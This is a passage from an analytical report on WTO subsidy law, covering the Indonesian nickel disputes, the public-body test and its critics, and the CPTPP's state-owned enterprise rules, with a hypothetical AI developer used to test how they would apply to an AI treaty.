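DS618 also dealt with who should answer for missing evidence. The panel rejected Indonesia's complaint about the use of facts available on PTPN. But it ruled against the Commission for using facts available on the independent producers. The Commission's reason was that the government had failed to make sure they returned their questionnaires. This outcome makes sense if a government can reasonably answer for a company it controls but not for others.

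The DS616 panel was less sympathetic to Indonesia on a similar point. It held that the Commission had no duty to write to the miners directly and could send its questions through the government. It also found that Indonesia had not proved the Commission wrong to blame the government for the miners' silence. The facts of the two investigations may explain the difference, but an AI inspectorate could not safely assume that a government is responsible whenever a private laboratory fails to reply.

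### Treating Chinese finance as an Indonesian subsidy

The Commission's most unusual step in DS616 was to attribute financial support from Chinese entities to Indonesia, the country whose steel it was investigating, rather than to China. The IRNC Group had received loans and credit from Chinese state-owned banks, equity from an investment fund for Chinese cooperation with South-East Asia, and interest-free loans and cheap equipment from its Chinese parent companies.

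The Commission reasoned that the Indonesian and Chinese governments had planned the industry together at the Morowali industrial park, where IRNC's plant stands. Indonesia had nickel and China had money and expertise, and the Commission found that Indonesia had made preferential Chinese finance a condition of access to its nickel. The main document was an agreement of April 2011, in which both governments promised to "encourage their respective financial and insurance institutions to give priority" to certain projects. The wording is fairly mild and applied to both sides.

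The Commission used a rule from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility to attribute the Chinese finance to Indonesia on the basis of the two countries' cooperation. Under Article 11, conduct that would not otherwise be attributed to a state becomes its act if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The Commission concluded that Indonesia had done this by actively seeking, or "inducing", the finance.

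The panel rejected inducement as a basis for attribution and relied heavily on the wording of Article 1.1(a)(1) of the SCM Agreement. Under that article, there is a financial contribution by a government, "i.e. where" one of four listed situations exists. Because "i.e." introduces an explanation, the panel read the list as complete. Both sides agreed that the list of conduct was closed, but the EU argued that the list of entities whose conduct could count was open. The panel answered that the article contains only one list, which covers both conduct and entities.

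The fourth item on that list deals expressly with governments that avoid the rules by acting through someone else, but it mentions only private bodies and funding mechanisms, not asking another government to pay. That made the omission harder to dismiss. The panel added that an entity is part of a "government" because of characteristics it shares with that government, not because the government persuaded it to act. The Commission had not claimed that Chinese banks shared such characteristics with Indonesia's government.

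Finally, the panel held that Article 11 could not add anything to the SCM Agreement that the agreement's text excludes. In 2011, by contrast, the Appellate Body had used the articles on state responsibility only to support its reading of the text.

The panel expressly left open whether one state's support could ever count as another's. It also did not decide whether a state becomes responsible for a subsidy when it adopts another state's conduct rather than merely encouraging it. Neither side asked whether an importing country may impose duties on subsidies that a government gives outside its own territory, so the panel did not consider that question. Because the Commission's legal theory failed, the panel did not check the evidence that Indonesia had traded nickel for finance.

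AI infrastructure could raise the same problem. If Tarnbrook's government persuades a foreign state bank to lend money for a data centre, a treaty would need to specify whether to attribute the project to the host state, the lending state or neither. Under the reasoning in DS616, persuasion alone would not make the loan an act of the host state.

### The US objections and the appeals

The United States, a third party in DS616, urged a broader reading before the panel ruled. In USTR's *Oral Statement of the United States of America* (2024), it pointed out that the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets importing countries offset "any bounty or subsidy", without saying who must provide it. It argued that the rules would have a serious loophole if a government could turn a punishable subsidy into a safe one by getting another government to agree to pay it.

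The panel replied to the loophole argument, which the EU had also made, that it had rejected only one method of attribution. That is correct but not very reassuring to an importing country, since the panel did not identify a method that would work. Indonesia did not rule out a direct WTO challenge to the Chinese support, but that would require a case against China instead of a duty based on Indonesia's supposed role.

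The United States also repeated its definition of a public body as any entity that a government is able to control. The panel did not adopt this definition, and neither Indonesia nor the EU had asked it to. The definition could be difficult to apply, as in the case of the nickel miners. Indonesia's power over their output, sales and prices looks like an ability to control them, but much of that power came from ordinary legislation that also applied to private companies.

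The EU appealed the DS616 report, and Indonesia appealed eleven days later (Fourinta 2026, *DS616*). Part of Indonesia's appeal would matter only if the EU overturned the ruling on inducement, while another part challenged procedural findings that had gone against Indonesia. Both appeals are suspended because there is no Appellate Body to hear them. The 21.4 per cent duty was still in force in August 2026. On the day of the DS618 ruling, Kanth wrote that the EU might either comply or appeal.

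Fourinta, who advises Indonesia's trade ministry but was writing in a personal capacity, sees the panel's caution as an "open invitation" for importing countries to experiment with new theories of attribution. Rubini, a legal scholar, is more positive and calls the panel's reading of the Agreement cautious and correct. But his *WTO Panel Report, European Union — Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Stainless Steel* (2026) also argues that the panel made it possible to use the international rules of attribution to broaden the subsidy rules.

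"Opened" may be slightly too strong, because the panel said it had no opinion on whether Article 11 could justify attribution between states in general. An authority that tried again would need to show that the host government had adopted the foreign finance as its own, for example by guaranteeing the loans or promising in writing to answer for them, and not merely that the government had asked for the money. It would also have to explain where adoption fits in a list that the panel considered closed.

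## Objections to the governmental-authority test and proposals to replace it

In the nickel dispute, the EU and Indonesia both argued under the 2011 test. Yet two years before it imposed the nickel duties, the EU had joined the United States and Japan in declaring that an investigating authority should not have to prove governmental authority. Many trade lawyers agree, but too few WTO members do for the text to change.

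### The American case

On 11 March 2011, the day the Appellate Body issued its report, US Trade Representative Ron Kirk called the result "a clear case of overreaching" (USTR 2011). US lawyers refined the objection over eight years of litigation and set it out at length after the second China dispute, in *U.S. Statements at the August 15, 2019, DSB Meeting* (USTR 2019). The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) is the meeting of all WTO members that adopts reports.

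The first objection is that Article 1.1(a)(1) refers to "a government or any public body", and two terms suggest two meanings. If a public body must hold governmental authority, it looks very much like part of the government, and the drafters hardly needed a separate term. This objection is slightly overstated, because the Appellate Body in DS379 upheld the finding that the Chinese banks were public bodies even though they were companies legally separate from any ministry.

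US lawyers also developed the argument about control over resources that they had made in the Indian case. In their view, governments and public bodies share the ability to hand out the public's economic resources, and an agency's power to regulate people is irrelevant to subsidies if the agency has no public resources to give away.

The point about regulators is the stronger half of the argument. The hypothetical AI company Tarnbrook can certify AI systems for hospitals, but an investigator can infer almost nothing from this about whether the public is paying for its cheap computing time. Under the governmental-authority test, the certificates could still make every sale of computing time count as an act of the state.

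The United States also said that the test had caused "no end of confusion", pointing to the three different readings that China put forward during DS437. A litigant's changing arguments are weak evidence of confusion, because lawyers try whatever reading might win. The panels' 2018 rulings on the Chinese suppliers and on Erdemir are better evidence, because they are hard to reconcile.

### Whether a steelmaker needs authority to sell steel

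*The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (Miranda and Sánchez-Miranda, 2019) raises the objection that critics of the test find most obvious, which is that regulators need governmental authority to restrain other people, but nobody needs it to sell hot-rolled steel or electricity, or to make a loan. The Agreement expects public bodies to supply goods, which commercial enterprises usually do, so a test suited to regulators comes close to removing state companies from the Agreement. Cartland, Depayre and Woznowski had similarly argued, in a 2012 article that USTR quoted, that an entity can channel government gifts without any power to constrain others.

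The Appellate Body had already removed part of this difficulty. In the Indian case it held that a public body need not regulate anyone, and in 2019 it held that investigators need not connect each sale to a governmental function. So a state steelmaker need not exercise governmental authority when it sells steel. Investigators look for that authority to decide whether the seller is part of the state. These rulings answer the charge that the test is absurd, but not the charge that it uses the wrong criterion. In a subsidy agreement, it seems more natural to ask whose resources are being spent than who performs governmental functions. An AI treaty would address a different question, such as who decides whether to train or release a model, so its drafters could not simply copy the American argument about resources either.

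Miranda and Sánchez-Miranda also suspect the Appellate Body of retreating without admitting it. It rejected control as the definition of a public body but now accepts meaningful control as evidence, which in practice brings back much of the old test. They doubt that a government could ever control a company without controlling its conduct, and they complain that asking whether a government influenced a company's prices duplicates the later inquiry into benefit.

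Their doubt about control is too strong, although the extra freedom India had given its mining company NMDC was a good reason to ask how far the government still ran it. Their claim that findings about cheap goods had almost no chance of surviving an appeal also needs qualifying. Less than four months earlier, the Appellate Body had left Commerce's revised public-body findings in place in DS437, although Commerce lost on price and specificity.

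### What China said when it joined

Some critics think the Appellate Body could have avoided the question for China because the answer was already in China's 2001 WTO accession documents. Chiang (2018), in *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and WTO's Anti-Subsidy Regime*, notes that in paragraph 172 of the accession working party's report, other members and China's representative appear to acknowledge that Chinese state companies may make financial contributions as government actors.

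In 2001 China acknowledged that state companies *may* act for the government, not that they always do, and a case-by-case test is consistent with that wording. If the acknowledgment amounted to a commitment, Commerce would not have needed its 90-page analysis of the Chinese economy. China's accession protocol does have a rule that treats subsidies as specific when state companies are their main recipients, but it covers the support these companies receive rather than the support they give. China's statements in 2001 also could not settle the status of companies in other countries, such as an Indian miner or a Turkish steelmaker.

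### The defence of the test

The Appellate Body defended its test by arguing that the entrustment route would cover a government that acts through a company. That route has a poor record in these disputes. Commerce declined to use it in DS379, and Chiang suggests that US officials avoid it because government direction may be practically impossible to identify. The European Commission used it against Indonesian miners and palm-oil producers and lost both times. But those cases concerned public regulation, so they do not show how the route would work against secret orders.

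The finding on Chinese banks is a better defence, because it shows that ordinary documents can meet the test. Chiang points to similar evidence for industrial companies. At the end of 2016, 69 of the 101 companies under the central state-assets commission were still subject to a 1988 law that required them to produce in line with state plans. An investigator could cite this as a direct legal duty. But the law would soon stop applying to them, since Chinese state media reported in July 2017 that all 69 would become ordinary companies by the end of the year.

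Defenders of the test also object to the main alternative, a rule based on majority ownership. Chiang argues that this rule would be too broad, because importing countries could use it against the products of almost any state company, even though WTO rules do not forbid governments from owning companies. It would also be too narrow, because it would miss private companies that a government steers through business associations, chambers of commerce and Communist Party committees.

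American lawyers have a fair reply to the first half of this argument, which is that an investigating authority must still prove benefit. A city-owned power company that charges normal rates has not given a subsidy, though it would have to answer a foreign government's questionnaire to show this.

The choice of test mainly affects state companies that do ordinary business, such as mills, mines and, possibly, AI developers. It matters less for public services. The original DS437 panel described governmental functions as "quite broad", and Chiang infers that state universities, hospitals and museums could be public bodies under the current test.

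### What 45 duty orders show

The United States has said that the test significantly limits governments' ability to fight subsidised imports. Chiang studied the 45 countervailing-duty orders that Commerce imposed on Chinese goods between 2008 and June 2017, 20 of them on steel, aluminium and other base metals. In 28 of the 35 cases whose subsidy programmes Chiang lists, Commerce found that state companies had supplied cheap raw materials, and this kind of finding failed in DS379. About 70 per cent of the cases involved cheap electricity, and more than 60 per cent involved policy or export loans.

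Chiang's annual figures, added up here by period, allow a rough comparison of the years before and after the 2011 ruling.

| Period | New US investigations of Chinese goods | New US duty orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | 8 | 0 |
| 2008–2010 | 18 | 19 |
| 2011–2013 | 13 | 7 |
| 2014–2016 | 21 | 13 |

Orders fell sharply after the ruling, but the ruling is probably not the main reason. New investigations had already dropped from ten in 2009 to three in 2010, and most orders come a year or so after an investigation begins. By 2016 new investigations were back up to nine, so Commerce was still able to impose duties.

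The rule on facts available is part of the explanation, and it can greatly raise an individual company's duty. In the 2008 steel-pipe investigation, Shuangjie, a pipe maker that withdrew, received a duty of 616.83 per cent, while two companies that cooperated received 29.6 and 44.9 per cent. Chiang found that Commerce used facts available to set most of its rates for cheap raw materials.

Commerce applied the rule to public bodies in a 2016 investigation of geogrids, plastic mesh used to reinforce soil. China gave Commerce the raw-material suppliers' business registrations and basic shareholder information, but not their articles of incorporation or information on whether their owners, directors and managers held government or Party posts. Commerce noted that China had produced similar information in earlier cases, had not indicated that it had asked the Party for it, and had not explained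 what it had tried or offered an alternative. State companies made 68.13 per cent of the raw material in China. Based on these facts, Commerce classed every producer that had supplied the investigated exporters as a public body.

The Appellate Body limited this in the Indian case. The substitute evidence must reasonably replace what is missing, and an authority may not choose it simply to punish silence, though it can still consider the silence when drawing inferences. Chiang thinks this rule and the governmental-authority test work well enough together, and the numbers give that view some support. But the study covers only investigations that ended in duties, and it cannot show how many of the findings would survive a WTO challenge.

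At least for China, the test seems to have affected the explanations Commerce had to write more than the conclusions it could reach. It was a greater obstacle in the Indian and Turkish cases, where a panel had more company-level evidence it could use against Commerce.

### The statement of January 2020

On 14 January 2020 the trade ministers of the United States, the EU and Japan met in Washington and agreed to seek changes to the SCM Agreement. According to USTR's *Joint Statement of the Trilateral Meeting of the Trade Ministers* (2020), they said that the Appellate Body's reading of "public body" undermined the subsidy rules and that a finding of governmental authority was "not necessary". They agreed to keep working on a new definition "on this basis".

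The ministers agreed on what was wrong with the test but did not produce a replacement, and they did not adopt the definition that one Appellate Body member had offered in a separate opinion six months earlier. Their three governments had argued for different things in DS379 and DS437. Negotiators of regional agreements had avoided the problem by defining state-owned enterprises by the state's shares, votes and board seats.

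The ministers' other proposals would have made evidence easier to get, or less important:

- They would ban some subsidies outright, including unlimited guarantees and certain kinds of direct debt forgiveness.
- For other especially harmful subsidies, such as excessively large ones, the government that gave the subsidy would have to show that it had no serious negative effects on trade or capacity.
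- If a government failed to report a subsidy to the WTO and another member reported it instead, the subsidy would become illegal unless the government supplied the missing information by a deadline.

None of this removes the need for a definition, because a guarantee from a state-owned bank is a subsidy only if the bank is a public body or the state told it to act. But the third proposal would be useful in an AI treaty. If a government left a laboratory off its list of state developers and another country reported the laboratory, the government would have to explain the omission before inspectors had proved who controlled it.

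### The end of the Appellate Body's work

Every WTO member must agree to new Appellate Body appointments, so one government can keep seats empty. According to Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, the United States first used this power under President Obama. In 2011, the year of the DS379 ruling, it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, its own nominee. The only reported explanation was that her reappointment did not fit the administration's plans for the institution, so the timing at most suggests a link to the ruling. In 2016, the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, complaining of "abstract discussions" in his rulings. WTO members later filled both seats.

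The Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms ran out, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needed to hear a case. The Biden administration continued the policy. In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection process for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

The public-body ruling was one of many US grievances against the Appellate Body. Hart and Murrill's list includes missed deadlines, former members who stayed on to finish cases, advisory opinions, and the treatment of past rulings as binding precedent. The United States also objected to how the Appellate Body read the rules on discrimination, emergency import limits and the calculation of anti-dumping duties. Some of the dissatisfaction is older than the ruling, since Congress told US negotiators in 2002 to seek more deference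 to American agencies in trade disputes.

USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) lists "public body" first among the rulings that USTR considered wrong in substance, and gives it eight pages, compared with more than fifty for procedural complaints. Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative who oversaw the blockade, also had the broader objection that the WTO was becoming "a litigation-centered organization" instead of a place to negotiate, as quoted in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020). *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) called USTR's report "sophomoric" and replied that the United States had lost more WTO cases than any other country.

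The definition therefore mattered a good deal, especially because it affected American policy towards China, but a different ruling in 2011 would probably not have saved the Appellate Body. The concern has outlasted the officials who made it prominent. According to a commentary on the website of WITA, a Washington trade association, the Biden administration and Congress shared it.

The blockade has not helped the United States get rid of the test. Panels still apply the 2011 definition, as the nickel panel did in 2025, and there is no longer an Appellate Body to reconsider it. The EU and several other members have set up an interim appeals arrangement, which could in principle produce a new reading, but the United States has not joined.

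### Where reform stands in 2026

WTO members are discussing reform in four groups, one of which covers subsidies and unfair competition under the name "level playing field". *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes how differently governments understand that phrase. In December 2025 the United States complained of economic systems that were incompatible with WTO principles. In January 2026 the EU asked for stronger rules on the non-commercial behaviour of SOEs, including hidden support that passes through them. The African Group wants more room for its members' own industrial subsidies and has proposed reviving a category of permitted subsidies, including those for research, that expired in 2000. China rejects what it calls "one-sided narratives" about fairness.

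Naidu, who works at the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, thinks the United States has lost the standing to lead this discussion. In January 2026 a WTO panel found that American clean-energy tax credits illegally favoured domestic materials. The United States had not contested the breach, relying instead on an exception for public morals, and in February it appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The case helps explain why the proposals look one-sided, though it does not weaken the American legal argument about public bodies. A tax credit comes directly from the government, so the definition of a public body does not matter. A broader definition would mainly affect countries that support industry through state companies.

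The level-playing-field group spent its October session on papers from Australia and Paraguay and on how well members report their measures (WTO, 2026). On 30 October the chair of the subsidies committee expressed serious concern about persistently low compliance with subsidy reporting requirements (WTO, *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee*, 2026). Peter Ungphakorn's *WTO REFORM* (Trade β Blog, 2026) quotes an expert who called the October reports on the talks "soul destroying reading".

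Talks on restoring appeals continue separately, and in September members agreed that they first needed to relearn the dispute system's history. On 30 November, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). Members are aiming for some outcome at their next ministerial conference, in 2028. WTO panels will probably keep asking whether a company has governmental authority at least until then.

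## The CPTPP's ownership thresholds

In January 2020, the trade ministers of the United States, the EU and Japan rejected the governmental-authority test. Japan already belonged to a trade agreement that does not use that test, the CPTPP, which took effect in December 2018 and now has 12 members, including Canada, Australia, Viet Nam and the United Kingdom. Officials who apply Chapter 17, the agreement's chapter on SOEs, look at what kind of business a company does, then count shares, votes and board seats. They do not have to study a country's institutions or prove that a minister gave orders.

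### Shares, votes and board seats

Under Article 17.1, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, an SOE is an enterprise "principally engaged in commercial activities" in which a member country has at least one of the following:

- direct ownership of more than half of the share capital;
- control of more than half of the votes through its ownership interests;
- the power to appoint most of the board of directors, or most of an equivalent management body.

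Any one of these is enough, even if the government has never used its position. If India had been a CPTPP member, its 98 per cent stake in the mining company NMDC would have made NMDC an SOE, regardless of the company's freedom to run its own affairs, which Commerce failed to consider in DS436.

The table applies the three counts to Tarnbrook, the hypothetical AI company. In every case it sells access to its models for profit.

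| The state's position in Tarnbrook | Is Tarnbrook an SOE? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The treasury owns 51 per cent of the shares, without votes | Yes | The state directly owns more than half of the capital |
| The treasury owns 10 per cent of the shares, with ten votes each, and all other shares have one vote | Yes | The state has 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53 per cent |
| The state owns no shares, but a law lets a minister appoint six of the 11 directors | Yes | The state can appoint most of the board |
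| The treasury owns exactly half of the shares and votes and appoints four of the eight directors | No | Every threshold requires more than half |
| The treasury owns 49 per cent of the shares and votes and appoints five of the 11 directors | Probably not | All three figures are below half |
| The state owns no shares, but a law lets a minister dismiss the chief executive and choose which models the company trains | No | Neither power is on the list |

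The 49 per cent case is the least certain. If the other shareholders are scattered and only 80 per cent of the votes are cast at a meeting, the state casts 49 of every 80, or 61 per cent, which is enough to win any simple-majority vote. Matsushita and Lim argue that the word "controls" would be superfluous unless it covered control in fact, which could bring such a company within the definition. Their reading makes sense of the wording, but it would bring back the judgement that fixed thresholds avoid. The USMCA expressly covers minority control.

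In the last case, the minister has more say over Tarnbrook's research than most majority shareholders would, yet the company is private under the CPTPP. A company is also private if the state's only holding is a "golden share", a single share that carries special rights such as a veto. Matsushita and Lim mention a press report that a congressional aide considered this an unforgivable loophole. A government could sell enough shares to cut its stake from 51 to 49 per cent and keep a golden share, and the company would no longer count as state-owned even though the government had given up little influence.

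### Which businesses count as commercial

A company wholly owned by the state is not an SOE unless it is also "principally engaged in commercial activities". An activity is commercial if the enterprise aims to profit from it and sells the resulting goods or services in quantities and at prices it chooses.

*State-owned enterprise, Subsidies*, a guide by Japan's trade ministry (METI), explains that non-profit bodies and bodies that charge only enough to recover their costs do not meet this condition. Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for state-owned enterprises?* gives public transport systems as an example. By the same reasoning, a national AI institute that trains large models would not be an SOE if it gave them away or charged users only for the computing time they consumed.

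The exclusion makes sense in a trade agreement because a body that does not seek profit is less likely to take customers from foreign firms. It would be a poor fit for a treaty about dangerous AI capabilities, since a model is no safer because its developer does not seek profit. Dropping the profit condition from the CPTPP's definition would bring in government laboratories, but it would also remove the reason for treating SOEs as a separate group of commercial competitors.

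Under the rule on prices and quantities, closer state control could also take a company out of the definition. If a minister sets the prices that one state company charges, the company no longer determines them, so its sales may not count as commercial.

The chapter sets no percentage for "principally". A state laboratory that does mostly defence research but also sells a popular chatbot might fall outside the definition, even if the chatbot has more customers than its private rivals. METI points out that Japan's agreement with the EU omits the word and is therefore wider. That agreement also has a fourth route, for companies whose actions the government has the legal power to direct. This would probably cover Tarnbrook when the minister chooses its models.

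A treaty text published by USTR is narrower in two respects. Under it, a cost-recovery body does not become commercial by earning some incidental surplus, and sales of goods mainly to government authorities for their own use are not commercial activities. A state company that made drones only for its own country's armed forces would therefore fall outside the definition.

### The revenue threshold

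Most of the chapter's duties do not apply to smaller SOEs. The original threshold was 200 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on a basket of major currencies. Every three years the members raise the threshold in line with inflation in the countries or areas that issue those currencies, weighted by each currency's share of the basket. Each government then converts the result into its own currency at a three-year average exchange rate.

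The revenue threshold for 2022 to 2024 was 221,047,735.69 SDRs, according to the CPTPP SOE Committee's *2022 Committee Report* (2022). That was roughly $300 million, and about 10.5 per cent above the original figure. A company is exempt if its revenue from commercial activities fell below the threshold in any one of the previous three financial years.

The revenue exemption favours companies that grow quickly. Suppose the state owns all of Tarnbrook, a company with revenue of 100 million SDRs in its first year, 900 million in its second and 4 billion in its third. Tarnbrook is still exempt in its fourth year because its first-year revenue was below the threshold. Likewise, a state company whose revenue dips below the threshold for one year is exempt for the next three. An older state company with a steady 230 million SDRs a year has to comply, although it is much smaller than Tarnbrook.

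A revenue threshold is a poor measure of an AI developer's technical abilities, because a developer can train a powerful model before it has anything to sell.

### Funds, local governments and special cases

The chapter largely exempts sovereign wealth funds, which are state funds that only manage and invest a government's financial assets. To qualify, a fund must belong to an international forum of such funds or endorse its agreed principles. The exemption does not cover using a fund to give an SOE money on soft terms.

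In the treaty text, this exemption covers only the sovereign fund itself and certain vehicles for its investments, so a company that the fund controls can still be an SOE. METI's summary seems to extend the exemption to companies that sovereign funds own.

Pension funds receive wider protection. The chapter mostly exempts a state pension fund and the companies it owns or controls if the fund deals only with pensions and similar benefits, owes its duties to the members and is free from investment direction by the government. This would apply to Tarnbrook in its first years, when a state pension fund held 60 per cent of its shares, provided the government did not direct the fund's investments. An official would have to find out whether it did, which is close to the question the WTO panel faced about OYAK, the Turkish military pension fund. Applying the CPTPP can therefore still require evidence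 about government influence.

A separate annex exempts SOEs owned or controlled by a province, state or city from many of the duties in ten of the countries that negotiated the original agreement. None of the ten has to include these companies in its published list of SOEs. Malaysia and Viet Nam also exempt them from all the rules on commercial conduct. In these countries, an AI developer owned by a city government could therefore meet the definition of an SOE but have few of the obligations.

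The members promised to hold talks within five years on extending the rules to local enterprises. In November 2023, about six weeks before the deadline, they were still discussing when to hold the talks (CPTPP SOE Committee, *CPTPP Committee on Trade in State Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies 2023*, 2023).

Individual countries negotiated further exceptions. They could list activities of particular companies that would not have to follow the rules on commercial conduct and assistance, and some won special terms for state investors:

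- **Malaysia.** The chapter does not generally apply to Permodalan Nasional Berhad, which manages savings schemes for the public, or to Lembaga Tabung Haji, which manages savings for Muslim pilgrims. Companies that either fund owns or controls are also exempt. Like pension funds, both must serve their savers and be free from government investment direction. Companies that belong to a third investor, Khazanah Nasional, were safe from disputes for two years after Malaysia joined.
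- **Singapore.** Companies that belong to a Singaporean sovereign fund do not have to follow the rules on commercial conduct. The rule on assistance that they give to other SOEs applies only in certain cases, for instance if the government or the fund has appointed most of the board or the chief executive within the past five years.
- **Brunei, Malaysia and Viet Nam.** These countries had five years before they had to publish full lists of their SOEs. In the meantime, they had to list only companies with commercial revenue above 500 million SDRs, according to footnotes in the text published as the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018).

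Singapore's terms are the most interesting for an AI treaty because they keep the fixed thresholds for deciding whether a company is an SOE but make one of the duties depend on whether the state has used its control. An inspector would then need evidence of government interference only for companies that meet the definition, rather than for every company in the country.

### The duties that come with the label

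The CPTPP allows governments to own companies. Its main requirement is that SOEs buy and sell based on the factors a private company in the same industry would normally consider, such as price and quality, and do not discriminate against firms from other member countries. If Tarnbrook were an SOE, it could refuse a Canadian customer for a commercial reason, such as unpaid bills, but not because the customer is Canadian.

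An SOE may depart from commercial terms to fulfil a public service mandate, which must involve making a service available to the general public. Such a mandate might cover cheap AI tutoring for every household, but it would not cover cheap computing time for forty drone makers.

The second set of rules limits "non-commercial assistance", such as grants, cheap loans and underpriced goods or services that an SOE receives because the state owns or controls it. A government breaches these rules only if the assistance harms another member, for example by letting the SOE significantly undercut that member's producers. Unlike the SCM Agreement, the rules cover some services as well as goods.

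They also apply when one SOE assists another. In *The Dual-role Doctrine in the CPTPP* (2026), Ma, a doctoral researcher at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, calls this the "dual-role doctrine" because SOEs can both give and receive state support. Ma argues that it greatly lowers the burden of proof compared with WTO law, since nobody has to show that the giver holds governmental authority.

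Ma is right about the giver's status, but non-commercial assistance also requires the receiver to be an SOE. The state-owned steelmakers in DS379 would easily meet the CPTPP's definition of an SOE, but a cheap sale to a private pipe maker would not count as non-commercial assistance. A complaining government would have to argue that the steelmaker had not sold on commercial terms. A CPTPP member that wanted to impose a countervailing duty would still have to satisfy the WTO's test.

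Ma also thinks that the WTO concept of specificity has lost its central place, but the CPTPP has something similar. A government can prove that an SOE received help because of its ownership by showing that the programme is limited to SOEs, that SOEs are its main users, that they receive a disproportionate share, or that officials favoured them. This is much like proving that a subsidy favours certain enterprises.

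Two exceptions are useful to a government that wants its own AI company. First, services that an SOE supplies at home do not count as harming other members. Second, for services sold abroad from the home country, a government does not count as causing harm when it provides the initial capital of an SOE that mainly serves its domestic market, or buys control of such a company. A government could found or buy a national AI developer under these exceptions, and the chapter would matter mainly if later support helped the company win customers in other member countries.

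### Lists, questions and silence

Each member must publish a list of its SOEs, or send it to the other members, within six months of joining, and must update it every year. Governments therefore make the first classification of their own companies, whereas the importing country does so in a countervailing-duty case.

Another member can ask in writing about a listed company if it explains how the company may affect trade or investment. The answer must include:

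- the shares and votes that the government and its SOEs hold between them;
- any special shares or voting rights;
- the government titles of officials who sit on the board;
- revenue and assets for the past three years;
- legal exemptions and immunities.

These are good questions to ask about a state-backed AI developer, and they overlap with what Commerce asked in its Chinese investigations. But the article covers only SOEs and government monopolies, so it provides the least information about the companies that are hardest to classify. For example, if a state holds 45 per cent of a company plus a golden share, and its government says the company is not an SOE, other members have no right under this article to an answer about the golden share.

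In a formal dispute, a complaining government can also send written questions within 15 days of the panel's creation, and the other side has 30 days to reply. A second round follows the same timetable, so the exchange can take about 90 days. If a government fails to cooperate, the panel "should draw adverse inferences". The panel also cannot ask for further evidence that would help that government if the evidence is missing because the government did not cooperate. This resembles the WTO rule on facts available, except that a neutral panel draws the inference, not an agency of the importing country.

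### Companies that use the government's powers

Article 17.3 separately requires each member to ensure that its SOEs, other state enterprises and designated monopolies respect the agreement whenever they use authority that the government has given them. The footnote reproduced by the World Trade Institute gives examples of such authority, such as expropriating property, granting licences, approving commercial transactions and imposing quotas or fees.

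Under the CPTPP, ownership determines which companies are SOEs, and a further duty applies to particular acts of governmental authority. The International Law Commission's Article 5 similarly focuses on particular acts. Under the WTO test, by contrast, governmental authority determines the status of the whole company.

In its last phase, when hospitals need its safety certificates, Tarnbrook is not an SOE, because the state neither owns nor controls it. It is probably a designated monopoly, however, because the government has made it the only provider of a service. The government must therefore ensure that Tarnbrook's testing division follows the agreement when it decides on certificates, for example by treating foreign AI systems fairly where the agreement requires it. This does not make the division that trains models part of the state. Neither the revenue threshold nor the annex on local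 governments removes the government's duty, so it applies even if Tarnbrook earns very little from certificates.

An AI treaty could adopt the same separation, applying its certification rules to any entity a government had given the power to certify and its training rules to developers.

### How the chapter has worked so far

Members have complied unevenly with the duty to publish lists. By September 2022, Canada, New Zealand and Viet Nam had circulated their lists for that year's committee meeting, while Australia, Japan, Mexico, Peru and Singapore said they were still updating theirs. In 2023 the chair reminded all members to submit their notifications, and New Zealand reported that one more company had come within the rules.

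These problems are fairly mild, since the governments that were late did not dispute the definition. But most of the countries involved were wealthy or well organised and were classifying railways, power companies and post offices, and some still missed an annual deadline. The drafters of an AI treaty with a similar register would have to expect delays even from willing members.

No government is publicly known to have brought a dispute under Chapter 17. The agreement's first panel, on Canadian dairy quotas, concerned other rules. Members raised no problems with the chapter's operation at the 2023 committee meeting. That may mean that they are complying, or that the thresholds and exceptions leave little worth disputing. No panel has yet decided what "principally" or "controls" means, and the definition seems clear partly because it has not been litigated.

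The members are not fully satisfied with the SOE definition. According to the *2025 Committee Reports* published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), Canada proposed amending it during the agreement's first general review. At the same meeting in July 2025, members were still discussing how to calculate a revenue threshold that should have taken effect that January.

The review ended in November 2025 without a decision to renegotiate the definition. The *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) General Review Report* (2025), published by the UK government, recommends studying whether newer treaties and the OECD's guidelines make changes to the text necessary. The guidelines matter here because their control-based definition can cover minority stakes. Ministers then told officials to finish developing this and other initiatives, according to a statement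 also published by the UK government.

Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) reports that the members launched negotiations in Hanoi on 27 November 2026 to upgrade the agreement, on subjects including services, electronic commerce and customs, but not SOEs.

### China's application

China applied to join in September 2021. Its state sector would be by far the hardest test of the chapter, but the members have not opened negotiations with it. In early 2025, China was waiting with Taiwan and other applicants while Costa Rica's talks went ahead, according to Japan SPOTLIGHT (2025). In Hanoi, the members chose to start talks with the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and the Philippines, and to aim for an early conclusion to talks with Uruguay.

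The SOE definition alone does not explain the delay. Under the "Auckland Principles", described in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Canada’s Year as CPTPP Chair*, an applicant must be willing and able to meet the agreement's standards and have a record of complying with its existing trade commitments. The members also decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up an application for reasons unrelated to state companies.

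Chinese scholars treat the chapter as a serious obstacle. The literature that Ma reviews finds gaps between Chinese practice and the CPTPP on which companies the rules cover, commercial conduct, assistance and transparency. Ma is more optimistic and thinks China's own reforms are moving it towards the agreement, though slowly and only in part.

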